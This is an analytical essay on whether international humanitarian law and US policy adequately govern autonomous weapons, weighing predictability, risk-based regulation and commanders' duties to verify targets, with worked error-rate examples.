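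Defenders of existing law can add that unpredictable error is not new. Wood notes that a shell or missile may drift in ways nobody foresaw when it was fired, yet we still regard it as following the course its user set. He thinks the same is true of a weapon that uses machine learning. It carries out a process, sometimes with a random spread of results, and its user can make those results more predictable by restricting the targets or the choice of explosive.

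Human soldiers are harder to predict than shells. An army may post a frightened 19-year-old at a checkpoint without knowing what he will do when a car fails to stop. His officers cannot inspect his reasons beforehand, and the account he gives afterwards may be wrong. If opacity or unpredictable error alone made a means of fighting unlawful, armies could not use infantry. An autonomous weapon should therefore be compared with whatever the commander would otherwise have used, and the duty to choose the least harmful feasible means already requires that comparison.

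This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection from machines, but it does not show that a given machine is as safe as a soldier. Only data on both could settle that. Armies also have long experience of how fear and exhaustion affect people, and officers can rest a tired platoon or keep a nervous one away from a crowded road. They have no comparable experience of what will make a new classifier mistake a bus for a tank. The comparison with drifting shells has the same weakness, because gunners have measured how shells scatter.

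Under Wood's standard, a system must be "predictable enough for a particular mission", so less predictable weapons have fewer lawful uses. To apply it, a commander must know roughly how predictable the weapon is.

### Reliable at one task

Wood argues that the way to know this is to give the weapon a narrow task. He says the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or under development attack objects rather than people, and many of them raise no hard question about what is civilian. An incoming missile is hostile by definition. No civilian ship could reasonably be mistaken for a warship, and combat aircraft can carry electronic tags that identify them to their own side.

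A narrow task makes a weapon more predictable because testers can cover more of what it will encounter. The classifier discussed earlier makes errors on 1% of objects that resemble those in its tests. If 80% of the objects it encounters in use resemble the tested ones, its overall error rate could be as high as about 21%. If 99.9% do, the rate can be no higher than about 1.1%.

Some of Wood's examples are too simple. He says military aircraft fly far faster than airliners, which is true of fighters but not of transport planes or helicopters. He concedes that a radar-homing missile may strike a civilian radar station. He also notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults, which makes vehicles harder for both people and machines to classify. A task that was narrow during testing can become broad once the enemy changes its equipment.

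Wood and the ICRC also disagree less than his title suggests. He directs much of his criticism at sweeping claims, such as Human Rights Watch's 2012 statement that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. The ICRC would allow missile interceptors and many other weapons with narrow tasks, and Wood says in a footnote that his argument does not cover weapons that learn in ways their users cannot predict. They still disagree about weapons that target people, and probably about munitions with a frozen but opaque classifier. Even if Wood is right that the duty to distinguish cannot justify a general ban, states could adopt one for other reasons.

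### United States policy

US policy takes a similar approach. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons but does not ban any type. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's announcement, says the core of the policy did not change. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system is close to the ICRC's.

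Its central standard, as quoted in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, so a person need not approve each strike. Wood thinks the law also places the decision at this earlier stage. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says an army colonel was "simply wrong" to claim in 2021 that the policy required a human in the decision cycle. But the directive's "appropriate" is no more exact than the ICRC's "sufficiently".

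ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explains that senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions. One exemption covers guns that defend a crewed ship against missiles under an operator's supervision. The 2023 edition added a working group to prepare the papers for these officials. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the approval requirements had not changed and that senior reviewers still made the decision. Breaking Defense also reported that Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was "meant to give a green light" to project managers. Both may be right, since people are more likely to use a review procedure they understand.

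The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the deadline fell in early September. The department does not appear to have published a new edition by late 2026, though it may have issued one without publishing it.

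The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. Under the doctrine, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That practice would be stricter than Directive 3000.09 requires, but a press statement does not bind commanders.

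The department has also tried to make the law the only limit in its contracts with AI companies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that department policy requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the department took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

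### One fault in every copy

A serious objection to the comparison with soldiers is that soldiers make different mistakes, while every copy of a munition runs the same classifier. Suppose an army launches 200 munitions, each with a 1% chance of striking a civilian vehicle. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about two such strikes, and the chance of more than ten is below one in 100,000. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the day's light will trigger a fault present in every copy. The expected number is still two, but there is a 99% chance of no such strikes and a 1% chance that all 200 munitions strike civilians.

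Existing law does not clearly account for this difference. Proportionality concerns the harm an attacker should expect, and the average harm is the same in both cases. A commander who releases a single munition faces a 1% risk either way and may never consider the other 199. Someone has to consider the whole stock, but the rules on individual attacks do not specify who.

Defenders of existing law can reply that people also make the same mistake together. A false intelligence report can send a whole artillery battery's fire into the wrong village. A shared software fault may also be easier to correct, because one update can fix every copy, while retraining an army takes much longer. Once a commander sees one munition strike a bus, he has reason to expect the others to do the same, so the duty to suspend the attack would apply.

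These replies are persuasive if the army releases its munitions gradually and someone watches the results, but weak if the army releases all 200 within a minute or nobody learns what they hit.

### When nobody knows the weapon's limits

Wood gives commanders a list of questions to ask about any autonomous weapon, including what it does reliably, what it does poorly, and where it is likely to hit an unlawful target. A lieutenant in the field can answer them only from training and documents that others have prepared. If those people do not know the weapon's limits, even a careful lieutenant can only guess.

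US practice gives some reason for concern. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office questioned ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as Wood would want. But three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. These ten projects are a small sample of more than 300. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

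The problem is harder because, under a rule from a trial of German generals after the Second World War, a court should judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. Wood uses the rule to explain why an infantryman in a trench would have to spare a wounded soldier whom a pilot attacking the same trench need not recognise. Applied to an untested weapon, the rule could make it harder to hold the officer who launches it accountable if the army has found out little about it.

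Wood answers that a weapon's limitations never excuse a breach. He defends using autonomous weapons only where they function reliably and combatants can make "reasonable and defensible assessments" of what will follow. A commander who cannot make such an assessment should not launch the weapon near civilians. Because of the duty to verify targets, an officer could not defend himself by saying he had never asked what the weapon might mistake for a tank.

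This reading of the law seems right, but it relies on armed forces being willing to leave a weapon unused until they understand it, and they are under pressure to move quickly. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must also issue interim approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not change the rules on operational use. It also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable because troops may die while waiting for a defence against drones. But reviewers who can read a test report in ten days can seldom run new tests in that time if the report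 omits the conditions in which the weapon will operate.

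## The case for a limit on acceptable risk

A lieutenant deciding whether a munition is "predictable enough" for a mission needs a threshold, and neither the ICRC's "sufficiently" nor the Pentagon's "appropriate" provides one. Some writers accept that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree and want regulators to set in advance how much risk is tolerable, and for which uses. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues develop this idea in most detail in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They note that the CCW's expert group agreed in 2019 that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying these weapons, but states have no shared method for doing it.

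### Why some unpredictability remains

In a 2022 report on AI in national security, Taddeo and colleagues define the predictability problem as the difficulty of foreseeing what an AI system will do when it is deployed. They give two reasons why engineering cannot remove it. Building such a system involves so many stages that nobody can account for every source of error, and even a system without errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. For instance, a munition with a perfect classifier could correctly identify a tank that its crew had abandoned and that children were now climbing on.

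Taddeo and colleagues recommend adapting a principle from British safety law known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". It sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and whoever runs a tolerable risk must keep reducing it until further reduction would be unreasonable. They add that the acceptable risk should be lower where a decision has a greater impact, and that the assessment should cover the people and the machine as a team. They also warn that an ALARP framework would not be enough alone.

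Blanchard, Taddeo and colleagues carry this over to weapons. They describe predictability as a spectrum, with simple mechanical devices near one end and, near the other, systems so erratic that no armed force would or should use them. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would need a cut-off between the two, and they think predictability alone cannot determine where it should be. A very unpredictable component may be acceptable if its effects are negligible. A weapon's hardware also limits what its software can do. A munition with fuel for 20 minutes cannot hit a village an hour's flight away, however badly its classifier performs.

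### The components of risk

The paper adapts a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The size of a risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and four things determine these:

- **Hazard** is whatever could cause the harm. For an autonomous weapon, this includes the degree of autonomy, the quality of target recognition, any in-service learning, the warhead, and how far and how long the weapon operates.
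- **Exposure** is what lies within the hazard's reach, such as civilians, friendly troops, bridges or groundwater.
- **Vulnerability** is how badly those exposed would suffer. People who cannot afford to leave, or who depend on medical devices that an attack could disrupt, are more vulnerable than their neighbours.
- **Response** covers measures that reduce the risk, from geofences, time limits and remote shut-off to outside audits and clear rules on liability.

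These factors can make each other worse. For example, a malfunction may set off a chain of unintended strikes, and a weapon's long range makes its operator less likely to notice the first one. Blanchard and colleagues also include outside pressures, such as a government rushing a weapon into service before testing is finished. Overly strict regulation is also a risk, because it could block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

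This breakdown is useful because different people control different parts. A commander, for example, cannot retrain a classifier but can keep the munition away from a road full of lorries. The breakdown also treats predictability as one input among several, which is better than asking in the abstract whether a weapon is predictable enough.

### Where the thresholds fall

Blanchard and colleagues combine severity and likelihood in a matrix, which they offer as an illustration rather than a finished standard:

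| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The columns give the probability of the harm, where 0 means impossible and 1 means certain. (The paper also puts a percent sign on this axis, which must be a slip.)

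Assessors then adjust the rating for what the paper calls background knowledge, the quality of the data, assumptions and expert agreement behind the estimate. They grade it as strong, medium or weak. In the paper's example, a targeting error in the lowest probability band, estimated from weak knowledge, could count as heavily as a well-understood event one band higher.

The rating still does not settle whether anyone should accept the risk. That depends on the community's "risk appetite", which Blanchard and colleagues would find by weighing the harm to legal and moral principles against the benefit of using the weapon. They borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In simplified notation it is

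*R* = (*I* × *a*) / (*C* × *b*)

where *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction, and *C* is how important the competing interest is in the case, such as national security. The values *a* and *b* are the weights the community gives to the principle and the interest in general. A high *R* favours protecting the principle, so the community should tolerate less risk.

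The outcome is a rating of the weapon, in a given setting, as broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions or unacceptable. The safeguards range from voluntary codes of conduct to complete prohibition. Blanchard and colleagues do not say which rating triggers which safeguard. Presumably, extreme risks call for prohibition, negligible ones for voluntary codes, and those in between for conditions such as certification, audits or limits on where the weapon flies. They also leave numbers out of the formula, because states do not agree on risk levels and any figures could look arbitrary.

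### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

The paper does not rate any actual weapon, but its method is easy to apply to one, such as a warship's defence gun that fires at incoming missiles. The gun's hazard is considerable, because it fires without waiting for approval and could in principle shoot down an airliner. Exposure is usually small at sea, an operator watches and can stop the gun, and the navy has long trial records. The harm would be major, but its probability is far down the lowest band and the knowledge behind that estimate is strong, so the matrix gives a low risk. The benefit is large, since a missile that gets through may kill the crew. A regulator would probably allow the gun if someone supervised it, and would want a new assessment before the ship switched it on in a harbour beside an airport.

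When the loitering munition with the image classifier searches for tanks on a road near a town, with the earlier mix of 10 tanks and 1,000 lorries, about half of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If it dives at the first vehicle it flags, the probability of hitting a civilian one is about 0.5. This risk is high on the matrix whether the harm counts as moderate, serious or major. If the army instead sends the munition to an area with ten tanks and one lorry, the probability falls to about one in 1,000 and the risk becomes low or negligible. But if the army is only guessing about the traffic, its knowledge is weak, and moving the estimate up one band makes a serious or major harm a high risk again.

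So a regulator could approve the munition for empty country and refuse it near the town. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* also favours judging particular uses of a weapon over judging the weapon as a whole. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) compare a similar pair of cases, missile defence and attacks on targets of opportunity in populated areas, and propose requiring a different level of human control for each. Wood would reach similar results in both cases, but he leaves the judgment to the commander, whereas the risk-based view would have someone else set the limit beforehand, when nobody is under fire.

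The exercise also shows a serious fault in the matrix. Its lowest band runs from 0 to 0.2, so a munition with a 15% chance of causing a major disaster gets the same "low" rating as the ship's gun. The differences that matter most for weapons, between one in ten and one in 100,000, all fall inside one column. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge criticism of such matrices and mention an alternative, continuous scales, that would help.

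A regulator must also specify what the probability refers to, such as a single launch or a whole stock of munitions. The paper does not specify which. A munition with a 1% chance of major harm per launch rates as low risk, but over 100 independent launches the chance of at least one such harm is about 63%, which rates as extreme. A limit on a whole stock could solve a problem that the rules on individual attacks neglect, because it would account for a fault shared by every copy.

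### Failures too rare to measure

Critics can object that a limit on risk is useless if nobody knows the risk. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably and harmfully in real conditions. Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes a great many trials, and trials are weak evidence about conditions they did not include. The ratings in the matrix may therefore be guesses presented as measurements. Blanchard and colleagues concede that different regulators could rate similar weapons differently, and that developers might stop taking the ratings seriously.

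The adjustment for background knowledge is meant to answer this objection by counting ignorance against the weapon. This is better than treating the test result as the truth, but moving up one band is as arbitrary as the bands themselves. It would be more principled to use the top of the range that the evidence allows. If the error rate could be anything from under 1% to about 21%, as in the earlier example, a cautious regulator would assume 21%. The manufacturer could lower that figure by testing more widely, or the army could do so by using the weapon in a narrower range of conditions.

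Under the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", some precautions are worth taking whatever the probability of error. Even without knowing how often a classifier mistakes buses for tanks, an army can see that a geofence around a town would reduce the number of buses hit. The scheme therefore seems to work best where it limits exposure and severity, which people can often check, and worst where it relies on a precise error rate. Its practical rules would then look much like the ICRC's limits on area and duration. A regulator would still need some estimate of the error rate to decide which weapons are too dangerous even with every precaution in place.

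### Who may set the limit

British safety law is backed by a state with a legislature and regulators, but no comparable body exists for war. Blanchard and colleagues want the threshold to come from deliberation in a legitimate forum that includes armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations, and they admit that defining a global community for this purpose is harder than defining a national one. States already discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state can block a threshold.

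The attacking state gets most of the benefit of the munition, while the people living in the town bear much of the risk and have had no say in how much risk the attacker accepts. If each state applies Alexy's formula for itself, a government that thinks it is losing a war can raise *C*, the score for the military interest. Suppose the interference with the principle protecting civilians scores 4, the military interest scores 2, and the general weights are equal. Then *R*, the ratio of the two scores, is 2, which favours the civilians. If the government raises the military interest to 4, *R* falls to 1 and the civilians lose that advantage, although nothing about the weapon has changed.

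Supporters can reply that states could agree on a method before they agree on a threshold. *Risks and Control Measures for Building Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Maathuis, 2025) calls for international cooperation on standard risk assessments and certification. Two states using the same method might still set different limits, but each could see whether the other had used weak data or assumed that a road would be empty. Armed forces could also start within their own countries. Opinio Juris' *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024), written by someone with 36 years in the military, proposes a five-tier hierarchy of risk for military AI, with safe, lawful and ethical use as the goal for every country's forces.

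A common method is probably the most that states could agree on soon. It would be worth having, but the state that wants to use the weapon would still set the threshold. The weapons review under Article 36 might provide a check, although Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it is suitable at present, because the article says so little about what a review must contain.

### A quota of civilian deaths

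If regulators agreed to tolerate one mistaken strike on civilians in every 1,000, an army that launched 5,000 munitions could expect five such strikes and might come to regard them as permitted. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that even perfect compliance with the law of war is compatible with wrongful killing on a massive scale, and the same could be true of perfect compliance with a numerical limit. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, traces the principle of distinction to non-consequentialist foundations, meaning moral reasons that do not reduce to totals of good and bad outcomes. On such a view, a civilian killed by the weapon can still have been wronged, even if its error rate is low.

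The formula makes this worse by using distinction as an example of a principle to weigh against military interests. IHL lets attackers weigh *incidental* civilian harm against military advantage, but no advantage, however large, entitles them to make civilians the target. Blanchard and colleagues say that the weighing never eliminates a principle, which is weaker than what the law provides. Their formula is better suited to proportionality, and they would do well to confine it to that. (Whether IHL tolerates a rate of mistaken strikes at all is a separate dispute.)

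A limit need not work as an allowance, however, if regulators use it to decide whether to approve a weapon and leave the commander's duties in each attack unchanged. An officer who saw a bus on the road would still have to call off the strike, even if the munition's record was well within the limit. Under ALARP, an army that meets the limit must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. Armed forces also accept some rate of error whenever they field a weapon, even if nobody writes it down, and publishing a figure lets outsiders dispute it. The Oxford Internet Institute's podcast with Taddeo, *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?*, calls for public debate on what levels of risk are acceptable.

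A limit on the amount of risk does not determine who should bear it. The idea of due care addresses that question. *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 paper by Blanchard and Taddeo, connects due care with predictability and distinction. Wood cites the paper in connection with the objection that unpredictable features make some autonomous weapons inherently indiscriminate. Due care, as Blanchard and colleagues explain it, comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, and requires combatants to accept greater danger themselves to reduce the danger to civilians. An army near the town might be able to send a patrol to confirm that the vehicles on the road are tanks. The patrol could come under fire, whereas launching the munition from 30 kilometres away puts no soldier at risk. If the munition satisfies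 the numerical limit, the army has no reason under that limit to send the patrol, but due care might require it.

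## Does the law require foresight of each strike?

Whether existing law would require the army to send that patrol depends on what a commander must know before a weapon strikes. On one reading, he must consider every strike the weapon might make and be satisfied that each would be lawful. On another, he may launch the weapon if he knows its mistakes will be rare. The wording of Additional Protocol I fits neither reading well. It does not require certainty about any target, but it ties the commander's duties to the particular things he attacks, so a low overall rate of mistakes is not enough.

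### What the articles require

Article 48 contains the duty to distinguish, but it does not mention foresight, probability or error. Those matters come in through more detailed provisions.

Article 51(4) forbids indiscriminate attacks and lists three kinds:

- (a) attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- (b) attacks using a method or means that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
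- (c) attacks using a method or means whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires.

Firing an accurate rifle into a crowd because an enemy may be somewhere in it falls under (a). Firing a rocket at a barracks in a city falls under (b) if the rocket cannot reliably hit anything smaller than the city. The ICRC takes (c) to include effects that nobody can control in time or space, such as those of a spreading disease.

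A weapon can pass legal review and still be unlawful to use in a particular attack. It is easy to confuse an unlawful weapon with an unlawful attack because parts (b) and (c) of Article 51(4) closely match the customary ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A legal reviewer applies that ban before the army issues a weapon and considers the whole range of its expected uses, while a commander applies Article 51(4) to a single launch, given the traffic on a particular road at that time.

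Some states would let a class of targets count as a "specific military objective", while others insist on one particular target, according to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023). On the stricter view, a commander who sends a weapon to find "rocket launchers in this valley" has not directed it at a specific objective. Using nearly any autonomous weapon would then break the rule, including the radar-hunting munitions that armies have owned for decades. The looser view fits practice better, but it needs some limit, because "enemy vehicles in this province" is also a class of targets.

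Article 57(2)(a)(i) comes closest to addressing foresight. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military and that the protocol does not protect them. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces the word "feasible" to the conference that drafted the protocol. One version of the ICRC's draft would have required attackers to *ensure* that they had correctly identified their targets. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and Belgium argued that the duty should concern the means an attacker uses rather than the result. The conference settled on feasibility. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target and is still wrong has therefore not broken this rule, which is hard to reconcile with any demand for certainty about each strike.

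The same article refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which means particular people and things. Sari points out that someone can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. An army cannot verify a category and then treat everything that appears to belong to it as verified. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević. It considered the status of the people targeted in each incident and refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

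National manuals differ on how sure an attacker must be. Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, according to a 1987 ICRC commentary, but Sari describes this standard as widely rejected. He thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a misidentification would cause. These standards all concern doubt about a particular target, not the error rate of a type of weapon.

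### When an attack begins

Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". This is easy to apply to a rifle, because the decision and the violence are a second apart, but a loitering munition may search for hours between launch and its dive. The attack could begin when a person activates the munition, or when the munition identifies a possible target, selects that target, or uses force. The starting point matters because the attacker must verify the target and weigh the expected harm before attacking.

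The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack, but one that begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and that, by definition, no one intervenes between activation and strike. It also points to the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which starts applying several rules usually reserved for attacks when soldiers lay a mine, rather than when it explodes. If the attack begins at activation, the user has to assess all the possible strikes at that point, taking into account any changes in circumstances that he could reasonably foresee.

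According to the ICRC, the user must know that anything that could trigger the munition would be a lawful target, but does not need to know which radar it will hit or when. A naval commander with good reason to believe that there are no civilian ships within 100 kilometres can meet this requirement without foreseeing any particular strike.

If "any and all possible strikes" must comply with the law, as the ICRC writes, then hardly any weapon can be used lawfully, because a malfunction is always possible. But the same paper limits the user's task to *reasonably foreseeable* changes, and the treaty rule it proposes would allow a launch if the user can be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. Under this milder wording, a remote risk of hitting a civilian does not make the launch unlawful, though the ICRC does not indicate how remote the risk must be.

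Wood also focuses on the launch, but for a different reason. He argues that a machine cannot perform an act, so only the person who deploys it commits an act of violence. Yet he would allow some launches in which the commander expects the weapon to kill civilians by mistake, so treating activation as the start of the attack does not settle how much the commander must foresee.

Others think the attack begins later. Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, argues that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target. Jonathan Kwik, also in Sari's survey, traces much of the disagreement over the legality of autonomous weapons to different ideas of what an attack covers. If every firing is a new attack that a human must assess just beforehand, the law does not allow a weapon that fires without that assessment.

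The number of attacks in a launch also matters. If an army releases 20 munitions as a single attack, a very valuable hit by one might help to justify the civilian harm that another causes. The ICRC would allow this only if the strikes belong to one finite operation, such as destroying several radars to disable an air-defence system. Otherwise each strike has to be proportionate by itself.

### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen yet

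Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks the ICRC's account of activation cannot be right for the duty to verify. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one already checked. If a person picks out a particular bridge, people can complete all four tasks before firing. If the weapon will find its own target, nobody can complete the last task at activation, because there is no particular target yet. Sari concludes that the duty continues after launch and that the machine carries out part of the work.

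He illustrates this with two weapons. Before launching a Harpy, people decide that certain air-defence radars are lawful targets, load their signatures and set how close a match must be. The munition then detects emissions, compares them with those signatures and selects one emitter. This leaves little for the machine to determine, because the emission it detects is also what defines the target category.

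The SPICE-250 is a guided munition that, according to its manufacturer, Rafael, uses deep learning to learn the characteristics of a target type. The pilot normally assigns each weapon its target. Sari asks what would happen if the army sent a similar system to search an area for both air-defence vehicles and artillery. The system would have to classify each vehicle, rank the candidates, and track the one it chose until impact. It would also use learned visual features as proxies for the features that make a vehicle a lawful target, so its reliability would depend on how closely the two match.

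Sari uses this analysis against the ICRC's claim that nobody may delegate legal determinations to a machine. If people must finish verifying the actual target before they activate the weapon, no autonomous weapon can comply. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not, so Sari thinks the claim should be rejected. Article 57 places the duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but it does not prohibit them from using a machine for the checks. For example, the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and he argues that a system can apply this rule by holding its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level.

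The ICRC could resolve this dilemma and keep most of its position. Because the duty concerns conduct, a commander who has done everything feasible before launch may have met it even though no individual target existed at the time. The commander would have decided that anything matching the profile in that area is a lawful target, and the munition would carry out that decision. But this defence works only if the commander is allowed some risk of error, so the ICRC would have to give up the stricter version of its rule on "all possible strikes".

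Sari does not leave the commander free to trust the machine, either. Whether its confidence level is acceptable depends on the quality of the system and its programming. A classifier that reports 97% confidence is not necessarily right 97% of the time, especially on a road unlike those in its tests. The commander has to know before launch how well the machine distinguishes targets in the conditions it will meet. He needs much the same information to satisfy the ICRC, but the ICRC wants him to judge the possible strikes, while Sari would let him judge the system that will check them.

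Both also agree that a feasible human check can be compulsory. Sari holds that, other things being equal, people must verify the target if they could do so more reliably than the machine, unless the delay would eliminate nearly all the military advantage. The ICRC adds that an attacker who could have used a slower weapon cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that his weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. The army would therefore have to send the patrol if that were feasible, which depends partly on the risk to the soldiers. A low error rate would not by itself excuse the army from considering the patrol.

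Sari's argument is less persuasive when he extends it to proportionality. He holds that the rule applies only once the weapon has chosen a target, because nobody can assess the harm or the advantage before then. He sees three options at that point, each with a problem: sending the weapon's sensor data to a human who decides would slow the attack, leaving the assessment to the weapon is beyond current AI, and breaking off whenever the weapon detects a risk to civilians would severely limit its usefulness. However, Article 57 forbids *deciding to launch* an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. A commander can form an expectation without knowing the particular target, just as an insurer can estimate next year's fires without knowing which houses will burn. The commander may need to revise that estimate when the weapon finds a target, but should not launch if the expected harm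 is already excessive.

### Launchers and trucks

An invented example illustrates such an estimate. In tests, a weapon that searches for mobile rocket launchers struck 95% of the launchers it encountered and wrongly struck 2% of the civilian trucks. Suppose these rates hold in use, the weapon examines each vehicle once, and the army sends enough munitions to strike everything the weapon flags.

| Place | Launchers | Civilian trucks | Expected right strikes | Expected wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
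|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road | 10 | 490 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 51% |
| Quiet valley | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

As with the tanks and lorries earlier, the weapon is equally good at its task in both places. The odds that a vehicle it strikes is really a launcher are

(0.95 / 0.02) × (launchers / trucks) = 47.5 × (launchers / trucks)

The figure of 47.5 comes from the test score. The commander can use it to judge how strongly a match counts as evidence and to compare this weapon with another tested in the same way. The odds also depend on the traffic, which the test score does not measure. They are slightly below one to one on the busy road and 95 to one in the quiet valley.

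The national standards of doubt can be restated as a maximum number of trucks per launcher, although the manuals give no such figures. Norway's "more likely than not" would allow the weapon wherever there are fewer than 47.5 trucks per launcher. The busy road has 49, so it narrowly fails. If "reasonable certainty" meant 95%, which is only a guess, there could be at most 2.5 trucks per launcher. The valley has one truck for every two launchers, so it passes easily.

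This weapon is probably not indiscriminate by nature if its owner expects to use it only in places like the valley. But the ICRC would call launching it over the busy road an indiscriminate attack, because the user should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Launching it there would also breach the duty to verify, since nobody could reasonably believe that a vehicle was a launcher when the evidence suggested it was probably a truck. A defender of the attack could argue that the launchers were about to fire on a city and that the harm to the truck drivers was proportionate. That argument treats the drivers' deaths as incidental to an attack on the launchers, although each driver would die in a separate strike aimed at his own truck, perhaps kilometres from the nearest launcher.

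Even in the quiet valley, where the figure is only 1%, an average of 0.1 wrong strikes means that about one mission in ten would hit at least one civilian truck, if the errors are independent. This does not make the mission unlawful, because the law does not demand certainty. But a surveillance drone could perhaps follow five trucks individually, which would be impossible with 490. If the army has such a drone available, the duty to do everything feasible may require the army to use it to check the trucks, however good the test score is.

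The 2% may also hide a pattern. Suppose the test included 1,000 trucks and the weapon struck only the 20 that carried drilling rigs. The score would still be 2%. If someone is digging a well in the valley and all five trucks there carry rigs, the weapon will strike all five, although a 2% average implies only 0.1 strikes. A commander who knew about the rigs could foresee these strikes almost individually and would have to prevent them. A commander who had seen only the score could not foresee them, but the ICRC would say that he should not have launched without finding out what else could trigger the weapon.

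Bruun and colleagues found that states and experts seem to agree that users need some knowledge of how a system works and how it will interact with its surroundings. But they disagree on how much, and on whether unpredictability is itself a ground for prohibiting a weapon. The researchers recommend that states discuss specific scenarios. This is sensible because two governments that disagree about "foreseeability" in general might well agree about a particular scenario, such as one involving a busy road.

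### Scattered shells and mistaken targets

The errors of autonomous weapons differ from the scatter of artillery in where they fall, though supporters of these weapons often compare the two. Both create a statistical risk to civilians, and with both, no one knows beforehand exactly who will be hit.

Suppose gunners fire at a launcher that an observer has confirmed. Some shells will miss, and the danger to a truck depends mainly on how close it is to the launcher. A driver 100 metres away may be in serious danger, while one five kilometres away is in almost none. When the launcher-hunting weapon searches the same valley, distance from the launcher does not protect a truck. The danger depends on how likely the classifier is to mistake the truck for a launcher. A more accurate munition does not reduce this danger, because it would still be aimed at the wrong vehicle.

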